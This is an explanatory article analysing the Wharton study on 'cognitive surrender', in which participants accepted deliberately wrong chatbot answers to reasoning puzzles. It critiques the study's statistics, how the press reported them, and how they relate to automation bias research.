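# The Wharton "cognitive surrender" study: accepting wrong AI answers, trust and confidence

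## The study, its puzzles and its terms

In January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), reported three experiments in which people solved short reasoning puzzles, most of them with a chatbot they could use or ignore. A hidden instruction made the chatbot right about some puzzles and wrong about others, at random. People who consulted it mostly gave its answer, and in the first experiment they did so about 80% of the time even when that answer was wrong. News outlets repeated that figure in the spring and summer of 2026, along with the claims that access to the chatbot made people more confident and that those who trusted AI were easier to mislead.

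Shaw is a postdoctoral researcher and Nave is an associate professor of marketing. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, is a preprint, which means they made it public without waiting for a journal. It is on SSRN, an online repository for social science papers, where its entry is dated 11 January 2026, and on the Open Science Framework's preprint server, with the same abstract and totals. There was no sign of a journal version by June 2026. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, which means they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

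### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the bat and ball

The title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a division of thought into System 1, which is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and which people tend to avoid when they can. Nave gave an example of each in a call with The Capitol Forum, a news and analysis firm (*Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). People know from habit that two plus two is four. They have to work out 1,347 times 12, and may not bother unless they are paid to or happen to like arithmetic.

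Psychologists call accounts of this kind dual-process theories. In many of them, System 1 produces an answer, and System 2 engages only if something prompts it, such as a sense that the answer conflicts with something else, a lack of confidence, or a reward for being right. Nave said in the call that capacity is often not the obstacle, because System 2 may need nothing harder than school arithmetic. Shaw and Nave themselves call the division simplistic and cite several critics, including a 2018 article by Melnikoff and Bargh, "The mythical number two". They keep it because it accounts for a wide range of findings and has a well-known test built around it.

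That test is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as a three-item measure of the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind". In its most famous item, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), a blog post, quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that the total splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together would cost 120, which is 10 too many. If the ball costs *b* cents, the bat costs *b* + 100, so 2*b* + 100 = 110. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat 105.

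The other two original items work the same way. One asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48. The tempting answer is 24, half of 48. The correct answer is day 47, because the patch doubles to fill the lake the next day. The other item asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The pattern of the wording suggests 100 minutes, but the answer is still five minutes because each machine makes one widget in that time.

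Two features of these puzzles matter for the Wharton experiments. Wrong answers to each puzzle cluster on one number, the intuitive error. That error is also easy to catch, whether it comes from a person's own head or from a chatbot. Anyone can put the number back into the puzzle and see that it fails, without special knowledge.

The test also has a practical weakness, because many people have already seen it. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a blog post about a 2023 follow-up by Meyer and Frederick, reports 59 studies with over 73,000 participants on the bat-and-ball item alone. If a participant remembers the answer "5 cents", an experimenter learns nothing about intuition or deliberation. Shaw and Nave therefore used seven items adapted from a 2022 paper by Manfredi and Nave, who had reworded CRT questions to get around this familiarity. Like the originals, each item has one intuitive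 wrong answer and one correct answer.

### One trial, step by step

A trial is one participant facing one puzzle. For a participant who had the chatbot, it ran as follows.

Participants saw the puzzle in an online survey that also had a chat window connected to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They could ignore the chat or ask it anything. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that they could have talked to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

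A hidden prompt, which Shaw and Nave call a seed prompt, controlled only what the chatbot said about the current puzzle. If asked, the chatbot gave the correct answer on an AI-Accurate trial and the intuitive but wrong answer on an AI-Faulty trial. The study randomly assigned each puzzle to one kind of trial, so the same person met both kinds across the seven puzzles. Both kinds of answer came with a short rationale, and the faulty ones sounded confident. If the classic bat-and-ball problem had been one of the puzzles, the chatbot on an AI-Faulty trial would have answered "10 cents" with a brief explanation, and nothing on the screen would have marked the answer as suspect.

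The participant then typed an answer into a text field, with no options to choose from. They could copy the chatbot's number or enter anything else.

Shaw and Nave recorded whether the participant had consulted the chatbot and, if so, whether the typed answer matched the chatbot's. A chat-engaged trial is one on which the participant consulted the chatbot. The follow rate is the share of chat-engaged trials on which the two answers matched, and the override rate is the share on which they differed. The labels AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty apply to every trial on which the chatbot was available, whether or not the participant consulted it. Participants in the first experiment used the chat on 54.4% of AI-Accurate trials and 52.8% of AI-Faulty trials, so any figure for "accuracy on AI-Faulty trials" combines trials on which participants saw a wrong answer with a nearly equal number on which they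 did not consult the chatbot.

The study used a live chatbot, although printing an "AI answer" next to each puzzle would have been simpler. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Dolan (2026) quotes Shaw explaining that reading a hypothetical AI answer is not the same as deciding whether, when and how to consult a real assistant. The live chatbot also lets researchers see who opens the chat at all. Because participants chose whether to open it, only the quality of the advice was random on chat-engaged trials.

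After the puzzles, participants answered three questions on trust in AI and five on how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. In the first experiment, they also answered 15 questions on the wish for definite answers. Last, they took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once for all seven answers together in the first two experiments and after every puzzle in the third.

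### Three experiments

The first experiment compared people who had the chatbot with people who did not. In the other two, everyone had the chatbot, and the researchers varied conditions already known to weaken or strengthen System 2. A time limit leaves people less time to deliberate. Payment for correct answers gives them a reason to deliberate, and immediate feedback shows them when they are wrong.

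| | Participants | Groups, assigned at random | Brain-Only trials (no chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 359, in a university laboratory | 121 Brain-Only; 238 with the chatbot | All seven puzzles for the Brain-Only group, none for the others |
| Study 2 | 485 (138 in the laboratory, 347 online) | 228 with a 30-second limit per puzzle; 257 with no limit | One per person, at a random position |
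| Study 3 | 450, online | 212 with pay and feedback; 238 with neither | One per person, at a random position |

In Study 2, an answer that missed the deadline counted as wrong. In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and saw on screen immediately after each answer whether it was right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

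The table lists 212 people in Study 3's paid group and 238 in its control group. Shaw and Nave's methods text reverses these numbers, apparently by mistake. Each person in Study 3 had exactly one Brain-Only trial, and the note to a later figure counts 212 Brain-Only trials under pay and feedback. The standard errors also suggest that the table is right, based on a calculation that is not in the paper. The paid group got 64.2% of its Brain-Only trials right, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, which is what a group of 212 would produce. The standard error for a group of 238 would be 3.1 points.

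The Brain-Only baseline in Studies 2 and 3 uses less data than the one in Study 1. In Study 1, 121 people each worked on seven puzzles alone, which gave about 850 trials for comparison. In Studies 2 and 3, each person did only one puzzle alone, so each group's baseline has between 212 and 257 trials, and those trials come from people who had the chatbot for the other six puzzles.

Shaw and Nave also pooled their data into one analysis of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The three samples in the table total only 1,294. The pool also includes 81 people from a small online run of Study 1, whom Shaw and Nave left out of that study's own results. That makes 1,375, three more than reported. The main text refers readers to an appendix for exclusions but does not explain the difference. The trial count is also slightly short, since 1,372 people with seven puzzles each would give 9,604. These gaps are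 too small to affect any of the findings.

### System 3, offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave built a theory around these experiments that adds a third system to Kahneman's two. System 3 is their name for artificial cognition, which is reasoning done by software outside the brain that people can call on when they want it. They define it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the person using it. Nave described its appeal to The Capitol Forum as a combination of the other two, since its output looks analytical, like System 2's, and takes as little effort as System 1.

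In the paper, System 3 refers only to the AI, while offloading and surrender describe what a person does with its output. Secondhand accounts sometimes blur this distinction. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, for example, presents System 3 as a mode of the human mind in which a person outsources thinking.

Cognitive offloading, an older term in psychology, means handing part of a task to a tool while still using one's own reasoning to judge the result. A person who sets up a sum, uses a calculator for the multiplication and notices when the result looks absurd is offloading. Shaw and Nave draw it as a loop from the person's own thinking to System 3 and back for a check before the person answers. In cognitive surrender, this check is missing or reduced to a passing intuition. The person thinks about the question briefly, then adopts the AI's answer without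 verifying it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave as adding that the person adopts the decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

Surrender in this sense need not be a mistake. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best available policy in some fields, and Nave said in the April call that it makes sense to surrender to the AI if it is right. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, the established term for particular errors that people make because they rely on automated aids. Surrender is meant to describe a general disposition to stop deliberating.

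The definitions describe mental processes, but the experiments recorded what people typed. Shaw and Nave therefore inferred the process from the answer on trials where the participant used the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly. Whether giving the chatbot's answer shows that the participant stopped deliberating is disputed.

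### Percentage points and odds ratios

The paper reports differences in accuracy in percentage points, meaning one percentage subtracted from another. In Study 1, the Brain-Only group answered 45.8% of puzzles correctly, and people with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly on AI-Accurate trials. The difference is 25.2 percentage points, or a 55% rise in relative terms, because 71.0 is 1.55 times 45.8. On AI-Faulty trials, people with the chatbot answered 31.5% correctly, which is 14.3 points below the Brain-Only group, although the abstract gives the drop as 15.

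An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An accuracy of 71.0% means odds of 71.0 to 29.0, or about 2.45. An accuracy of 31.5% means odds of 31.5 to 68.5, or about 0.46, so the odds ratio is about 5.3. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the outcome is less likely in the first group.

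But Shaw and Nave report a ratio of about 14 for this same comparison. Both numbers can be right. Their statistical model accounts for differences in people's skill and in the puzzles' difficulty, and estimates how the odds change for a given person on a given puzzle. Raw percentages combine strong and weak solvers, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

People were right about 2.3 times as often when the AI was correct (71.0% divided by 31.5%), not 5.3 or 14 times as often. The paper itself confuses odds with accuracy when it describes an odds ratio of 16.07 in the pooled data as correct responding being over 16 times greater when the AI was correct. The odds were 16 times greater, which is a large effect, but accuracy could not have been, since sixteen times an accuracy of 31.5% would be about 500%.

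### What the press reported

Dolan's article appeared on PsyPost, a psychology news site, on 30 April 2026. Its headline is about trust, and Dolan wrote that participants with higher "general trust in technology" were more likely to surrender to faulty suggestions. Dolan also wrote that access to the chatbot inflated confidence "even when the advice was completely wrong". The article quotes Shaw as saying that about 80% followed incorrect advice in Study 1, and it includes the condition that this figure applies only when participants used the chat.

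The Next Web, a technology news site, covered the paper on 20 June 2026, saying that participants "accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time" and reported confidence "11.7% higher" than people who worked without AI. The 80% figure counts only trials on which participants opened the chat, a condition the article omits. The 11.7 figure is a difference in percentage points, between average ratings of 77.0 and 65.3, and the relative increase is about 18%.

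## What the 80 percent figure counts

The figure comes from Study 1, where 238 people had access to the chatbot. When they consulted it and it gave the intuitive but wrong answer, they entered the chatbot's answer on 79.8% of trials, compared with 92.7% when it gave the correct answer.

The 79.8% figure represents roughly 350 typed answers out of about 440 trials. In the study, 238 people completed seven puzzles each, for a total of 1,666 trials. About half of these were AI-Faulty, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of that half, which gives the 440. Shaw and Nave report a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) of 75.9% to 83.4%, so "about 80%" is a fair rounding. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it is about as wide as it would be if 440 different people had answered once each. The answers came from at most 238 people, and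 somebody who copies the chatbot once is likely to copy it again.

### From 80% to 42%

Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of AI-Faulty trials and never saw the wrong answer on the rest. When they opened it, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time, so they both saw and followed it on about 42% of all AI-Faulty trials (0.528 × 0.798). The table shows the same calculation for every outcome, using percentages that the paper reports separately.

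| Out of every 100 trials in Study 1 | AI-Accurate | AI-Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat not opened | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat opened, answer followed | 50.4 | 42.1 |
| Chat opened, answer overridden | 4.0 | 10.7 |

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% figure is how often people accept a wrong answer once they have asked the chatbot, while 42% is how often they end up with its wrong answer when the chatbot is available and using it is optional.

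When Shaw talks about the result, he usually includes the condition that people had consulted the chatbot. In Knowledge at Wharton's podcast *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, he said that "once they consulted ChatGPT" people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time", which is slightly too high but uses the right denominator. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* printed the exact rates without the condition, then quoted a sentence from the paper that includes it. It also reported that over 50% of participants chose to use the chatbot, but the paper's figure is a percentage of trials. The share of people who used it at least once must have been higher. In Study 2, 315 of 485 people (65%) used it on two or more puzzles.

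The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, an article about a different experiment, also omits the condition. A reader would naturally assume that everyone in the Wharton study received an answer and four in five accepted it.

### The pooled figure of 73%

In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all the studies, people followed the chatbot on 73.2% of the trials on which they had consulted it and it was wrong. Like the 80% figure, this rate excludes trials on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

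The pooled rate is lower largely because the Study 3 group that received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice far more often than any other group. Study 1 supplied only about a fifth of the pooled trials, according to a rough estimate based on sample sizes and rates of use.

The pooled figure averages over deadlines, payments and ordinary conditions in whatever proportions the researchers recruited, so having more data doesn't make it a better measurement of the same thing as the Study 1 figure. It would have been lower if they had put twice as many people in the paid group. The Study 1 figure is more relevant for people with no deadline, bonus or feedback, and the comparable groups in Studies 2 and 3 came out at about 75% and 80%.

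### Average accuracy with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Follow rates measure how often people took the AI's advice. Judging whether the advice helped or hurt them requires accuracy figures. In Study 1, accuracy was 45.8% for the Brain-Only group, 71.0% on AI-Accurate trials and 31.5% on AI-Faulty trials.

Press accounts mostly focus on the last number. But the chatbot was right on about half the puzzles and confidently wrong on the rest, so people with access to it averaged (71.0 + 31.5) / 2, or about 51%. That is about 5 points better than people did alone.

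The gain is too small to be sure of. Its margin of error would be about 4 points either way if every trial were independent, but the real margin is wider because people who solve one puzzle tend to solve the others. The safer conclusion is that this chatbot did no detectable harm on average, rather than that it helped.

Average accuracy does not fall, because unaided people get 54.2% of these puzzles wrong. That leaves more answers for correct advice to fix than the 45.8% that wrong advice could change from right to wrong. People also followed correct advice more readily than wrong advice. For both reasons, the 25.2-point gain from a correct chatbot was larger than the 14.3-point loss from a faulty one.

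The same figures imply that a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If it is right on a share *p* of them, average accuracy is 31.5 + 39.5*p*, which equals the unaided 45.8% when *p* is about 0.36. This assumes that people would keep consulting and following the chatbot at the same rates however often it failed, which they might not. It also applies only to puzzles as hard as these. On questions that most people can answer alone, wrong advice would replace more correct answers.

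Nave told The Capitol Forum that the key finding was that when the AI is wrong, people end up worse off than they would have been without it. That is true of the AI-Faulty trials, but participants also faced trials in which the AI was right, and overall they did about as well as they would have without the AI, or slightly better.

### The faulty answer is one that people reach by themselves

The experiment recorded whether a participant's answer matched the chatbot's, so saying that someone "followed" the chatbot wrongly implies that the answer is known to have come from it. With these puzzles, the answers would often have matched anyway, because the faulty chatbot gave the intuitive error, which is the wrong answer people are most likely to reach without help.

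Suppose someone reads the bat-and-ball problem, thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot, sees "10 cents" and types it. That trial counts as following wrong advice, even though the chatbot did not supply the answer. The chatbot may still have done some harm by confirming the error, since a person left alone might have reconsidered.

How much this matters depends on how often people give the intuitive error without AI. That can be measured as the share of wrong answers that are the intuitive one. *Slower is not always better*, a paper on response times in the CRT, lists this share among the test's standard scores. Shaw and Nave's main text gives the Brain-Only group's accuracy but not this share. However, Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people in such studies generally give either the intuitive answer or the correct one, so the share should be high.

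Other experiments put numbers on it. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, a paper on how familiarity affects the test, breaks down the answers to the three original items:

| Item | Correct | Intuitive error | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 28.3% | 68.1% | 2.3% |
| Machines and widgets | 55.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
| Lily pads | 53.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

The remaining answers were missing. Across the three items, 87% of the wrong answers were the intuitive error. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, which tested workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, found a similar pattern for the bat-and-ball problem. In that study, 43.5% answered 5 cents, 53.2% answered 10 cents and 3.3% answered anything else.

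If the 87% also holds for the reworded puzzles in the Wharton study, the Brain-Only group gave the intuitive wrong answer on about 47% of its trials. People with no chatbot would then have "matched" the faulty chatbot nearly half the time, so the 79.8% should be compared with a baseline of roughly 47%, not zero. The exact baseline is uncertain. It is 42% using the share for the widget item alone and 52% using the share for the bat-and-ball item.

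Correct advice also has a floor, since the Brain-Only group answered 45.8% of trials correctly. The match rate was about 47 points above the floor for correct advice and about 33 points above the floor for wrong advice. This comparison is crude because it sets people who chose to ask the AI against a whole group that could not.

A less intuitive wrong answer would have avoided most of this problem. If the chatbot had said that the ball costs 7 cents, almost every matching answer would have been copied, because hardly anyone arrives at 7 cents alone. But participants might have rejected that answer more easily, since it would have clashed with their intuition as well as with the arithmetic. Shaw and Nave used the intuitive error, which made the wrong advice about as tempting as it could be, but meant they couldn't tell from a single matching answer whether the participant had copied it or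 reached it alone.

### How many right answers the chatbot turned wrong

Random assignment gets around this problem by making it possible to compare accuracy between groups without knowing where any particular answer came from. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's published percentages.

Out of every 100 trials, the Brain-Only group got 45.8 right, and people with the chatbot got 31.5 right when it was faulty. Chance decided who had the chatbot, so the 14.3 missing answers are an effect of having it. But people opened the chat on only 52.8 of those 100 trials. If the chat made no difference on trials where it stayed closed, all 14.3 answers must have been lost on the 52.8 where it was open:

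14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27

For every 100 trials on which people consulted a faulty chatbot, they gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have alone. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, which relies on the fact that access to the chatbot was random to isolate the effect of using it, which people chose for themselves.

For correct advice, the same division (25.2 / 0.544) gives a gain of about 46 correct answers per 100 consulted trials. People who consulted a correct chatbot were right on 92.7% of trials, so they would have been right on about 46% without it, which is almost exactly the Brain-Only rate.

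Out of 100 times that people consulted a faulty chatbot, they typed its answer about 80 times. By these estimates, they would have answered correctly without it in about 27 of those cases. In the other 53 or so, they would have been wrong anyway, usually with the same number.

But the 27 leaves out people who had no idea of the answer, asked the chatbot and copied its wrong answer without checking. They relied on it completely, but they had no right answer to lose. A better measure of the chatbot's influence is how often it changed an answer when it could. People who consulted it would have solved about 46 puzzles in 100 alone, and with wrong advice they missed 27 of those, or roughly six in ten. They would have failed the other 54, and with right advice they solved 46 of them, or more than eight in ten. These high rates show that the chatbot had a strong influence, even though the baseline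 problem makes the headline number too big as a measure of harm.

Even if its assumption holds, the estimate of 27 is a net figure. Some people who would otherwise have been wrong may have found the wrong answer suspicious and worked out the right one. Any such cases offset losses elsewhere, so more than 27 right answers could have turned wrong, up to all 46 that could have been lost. The estimate also has a range of about 18 to 36 from sampling error alone, and the range is wider after accounting for each person's multiple trials.

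The calculation also shows that some accounts understate the effect of consulting the AI. Wharton Executive Education attributes the 25-point rise and 15-point fall to participants consulting the AI, but those figures cover all trials, including the many on which participants didn't consult it. On the trials where they did, the changes were closer to 46 and 27 points. Dolan also reports that accuracy fell to roughly 31% when the chatbot gave faulty advice. On the trials where people received that advice, accuracy was about 19%, and it cannot have been above 20.2% because a person had to override the chatbot to be right.

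### If the chat stays closed

These estimates assume that access to the chatbot changes nothing on trials where the person does not open it. Nave, one of the researchers, gave a reason to doubt this on the Knowledge at Wharton podcast, saying that the "mere existence" of artificial cognition changes how people use intuition and deliberation. If a chat window on the screen makes people think less hard even when they ignore it, part of the 14.3-point fall came from trials with the chat closed, and the loss per consultation was smaller than 27 points. For example, if the window alone lowered accuracy by 5 points on those trials, the estimate drops to about 23.

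The error could also be in the opposite direction. A clear explanation from the chatbot on one puzzle might have taught a participant to check the next one before answering. That would have raised accuracy when the chat was closed, and the loss on consulted trials would have been larger than 27.

The published figures allow a partial check. Each puzzle has one correct answer, so on AI-Accurate trials, people who consulted the chatbot were right if they followed it and wrong if they overrode it. Following it produced 50.4 right answers per 100 trials. The total was 71.0, so the other 20.6 came from the 45.6 trials with the chat closed. People were right on about 45% of those trials, compared with 45.8% in the Brain-Only group.

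Study 2 gave a similar result. Shaw and Nave call people who opened the chat once or never "Independents." Without a time limit, Independents were right on 51.5% of trials with the chatbot available, against 46.9% on the Brain-Only trials. With the limit, the figures were 34.0% and 32.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the check from Study 1, because the Brain-Only trials in Study 2 came from people who had the chatbot for their other six puzzles. If having it available made them lazier in general, both figures would have fallen together.

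### Who chose to ask

Even the close match in Study 1 could result from two opposite effects cancelling out, because the people who left the chat closed were not a random sample. Participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, while those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less often. Those with higher fluid intelligence may also have opened it less often, but that link fell just short of statistical significance. The closed-chat trials may therefore have come disproportionately from people who are good at such puzzles. If those people would have scored 50% without a chatbot available, their actual 45% would mean that its presence lowered their accuracy.

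The puzzles may also have affected whether people asked the AI. A person might ask only when a puzzle feels hard, or skip the chat when an answer comes to mind at once. On the CRT, that first answer is usually wrong, so it isn't clear whether the trials on which people asked were harder or easier for them than the rest.

For this reason, comparing trials with the chat open to trials with it closed mixes the effect of the advice with differences between people and puzzles. Shaw and Nave report some comparisons of this kind. In Study 2, the odds of a correct answer with the chat open were three times those with it closed on AI-Accurate trials, and about a quarter of those with it closed on AI-Faulty trials. In the pooled data, the more often people used the chatbot, the more closely their accuracy tracked its quality. Shaw and Nave call this a dose–response relationship, but participants chose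 how often to use the chatbot, whereas researchers set the dose in a drug trial.

Differences in skill do not explain these patterns well, though. If frequent users were simply weaker solvers, they should have done worse on both kinds of trial, but they did better on one and worse on the other. The patterns cannot show how large the effect is.

The comparison of 92.7% with 79.8% is more reliable. People could not know before asking whether the chatbot would be right about the current puzzle, and they opened the chat at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Those who received right advice should therefore have been very similar to those who received wrong advice.

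The estimate of 27 lost answers applies only to trials on which people chose to ask the AI. People who kept the chat closed might have ignored a wrong answer that appeared unrequested next to the puzzle, or they might have been misled by it just as easily. The experiment does not show which, because they never saw one.

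## Whether following a wrong answer means that thinking stopped

Shaw and Nave infer surrender, which happens in a person's head, from the answers people typed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person surrenders by adopting the AI's answer without verifying it.
2. People who consulted the chatbot usually gave its answer, even when it was wrong.
3. People with access to the chatbot were more accurate than the Brain-Only group when it was right, and less accurate when it was wrong.
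4. Therefore, people surrendered.

The data support both factual premises, but neither premise is about verification, so the conclusion follows only if people who verified a wrong answer would have rejected it. That is a fair assumption for many participants, since checking one of these puzzles takes only a little arithmetic. It does not hold for everyone, and we can't count the exceptions from the typed answers.

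Shaw and Nave call the gap in accuracy between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials the behavioural signature of surrender, but part of that gap would also appear if people checked every answer. In Study 1 the gap was 39.5 points, of which 25.2 came from the improvement on AI-Accurate trials. Careful people would have improved too, because checking a number is easier than finding it. Nave similarly told The Capitol Forum that correct advice should raise accuracy no matter what people do. Only the 14.3-point fall on AI-Faulty trials is hard to explain if people checked carefully.

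### Routes from a puzzle to an answer

Tri-System Theory, as Shaw and Nave call their account, includes several routes from a question to an answer. Here they are for the bat-and-ball problem:

| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Thinks of 10 cents and types it |
| Deliberation | Thinks of 10 cents, senses a problem, and works out 5 cents |
| Cognitive offloading | Thinks about the puzzle, asks the chatbot, and judges its reply before answering |
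| Cognitive surrender | Thinks about the puzzle briefly, asks the chatbot, and types its answer without checking |
| Autopilot | Passes the puzzle to the chatbot without thinking about it at all, and types its answer |

In one of the hybrid routes, which Shaw and Nave call verify-then-adopt, the person checks the AI's answer and then accepts it. If they miss an error, they type the same wrong answer as they would in surrender or autopilot.

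Shaw and Nave propose that a fluent, confident reply from an AI weakens the signals that normally prompt deliberation, so people never feel the doubt that would have made them check. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments did not measure doubt while people were deciding. The closest measure was the confidence rating people gave after each answer in Study 3.

### How Shaw and Nave scored the answers

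Shaw and Nave estimated how common surrender was from the pooled AI-Faulty trials on which someone had consulted the chatbot. They counted a trial as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer (73.2%) and as offloading if the person overrode it and answered correctly (19.7%). The remaining 7.1% were failed overrides, where the person rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

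The study's percentages describe answers, and the researchers inferred ways of thinking from them by assuming that each answer has one typical cause. Romero (2026) nevertheless wrote, in the newsletter article *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, that the researchers had measured surrender directly and that it was the dominant mode by far.

This assumption is a problem even when classifying people who rejected the chatbot. Suppose two people distrust its answer of 10 cents and work the problem out themselves. One gets 5 cents, and the other makes a mistake and gets 15. Both used their own judgement, but only the first counts as offloading.

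Anything that makes the puzzles harder to solve can look like an increase in surrender. Shaw and Nave report that a time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading. Under the limit, offloading fell by about 12 points to 6.2%, while failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The rise in failed overrides was therefore about two-thirds the size of the fall in offloading, and surrender rose by only about 4 points, to 80%. In Study 2's own results, the rate of following wrong advice under the time limit was lower, at 72.3%. The paper's main text does not explain this difference, which might come from treating missed deadlines differently.

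The scoring also leaves out every AI-Accurate trial, which is reasonable because a person who types "5 cents" after the chatbot says "5 cents" may have copied the answer, checked it or already worked it out. Neither surrender nor ordinary offloading can be identified on these trials. When people use a calculator sensibly, they usually glance at the result, find it reasonable and accept it. The Wharton scoring doesn't count this as offloading, because it requires the person to catch the AI in an error. The 73.2% and 19.7% therefore cannot describe how people use AI in general, or even how they used it across these experiments.

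### Three people who type "10 cents"

Three imaginary participants, all of whom consult a faulty chatbot on the bat-and-ball problem, show how much the surrender category can contain.

One of them deliberates but checks the wrong thing. She sees "10 cents", subtracts a dollar from $1.10, gets 10 cents and concludes that the chatbot is right. Such failures are probably common. *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022) describes an experiment in which Patel and colleagues removed the intuitive error from a multiple-choice version of the test and told people that one of the four remaining options was correct. People still chose wrongly on 27% of trials on average. They took longer than usual, but those who took longest were no more accurate.

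Another participant has already thought of 10 cents and asks the chatbot to confirm it. Many people would probably be in this position. In *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found that between 41% and 65% of students new to the puzzles gave the intuitive wrong answer to each original item without help. Shaw and Nave describe a person who surrenders as no longer constructing an answer, but this participant constructed one before asking the chatbot.

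They could reply that the chatbot still replaced deliberation. Levy cites evidence that many people who give the intuitive wrong answer respond more slowly and less confidently, as if they sense something is wrong. Without the chatbot, this participant might have acted on that doubt and recalculated. If so, the chatbot prevented a correction, which is a real harm. But his typed answer would look the same if he had felt no doubt.

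The last participant doesn't check the answer because ChatGPT has been right about her arithmetic questions for months. She fits the definition of surrender best, since she adopts the answer without verifying it. But she also judged the source reliable, and Shaw and Nave define offloading as strategic delegation, which fairly describes her policy. Their two categories overlap here because surrender depends on whether she checked this answer, while offloading depends on whether she had a reason to delegate.

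Shaw and Nave designed Study 3 partly to separate surrender from this kind of deference. They reasoned that if people follow the chatbot because they think it is accurate, telling them when they are wrong should make them follow it less. Feedback combined with payment raised the override rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. By Shaw and Nave's own test, then, people probably followed the chatbot in part because they thought it was accurate, although payment may explain some of the change.

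The same result also partly supports the paper's account. The extra overrides mostly produced correct answers, so many people in the ordinary condition could have caught errors that they let through. Some of the 73.2% must therefore have been unchecked acceptance by people capable of checking, but how much is unknown.

### Automation bias and how to observe checking

Psychologists were studying people who follow faulty machines long before chatbots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the standard definition of automation bias to a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, who described it as errors that come from using automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. In an earlier experiment by Mosier's group, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire and received an incorrect instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the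 engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. Only 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same error.

Following a wrong AI answer looks a lot like surrender. Shaw and Nave rightly distinguish specific errors from a general disposition, but their experiments counted only the errors. To show a general disposition, researchers would need to track the same people across different tasks and occasions, but each participant spent one session on seven puzzles.

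Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of automation bias, which helps classify the three imaginary participants. In the weak kind, people follow the machine without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong kind, they look at that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both require evidence that the person could recognise as contradictory with enough effort and suitable expertise. In the Wharton experiments, that evidence was the puzzle itself. Someone who could do the sum but didn't bother would show weak automation bias, while someone who couldn't have done it would show neither kind.

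Researchers on automation bias can sometimes observe whether people check the advice they get. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that sometimes gave wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues attributed some of the resulting errors to students looking up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. Researchers can't observe the equivalent check in the Wharton study, because participants would test an answer such as 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem in their heads.

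Another approach is to record people's own answers first. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. In 38 of those cases, or about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. A before-and-after comparison like this would separate Wharton participants who changed their minds from those who had already thought of 10 cents. But committing to an answer first makes people think about the puzzle, which could prevent the behaviour that Shaw and Nave wanted to study.

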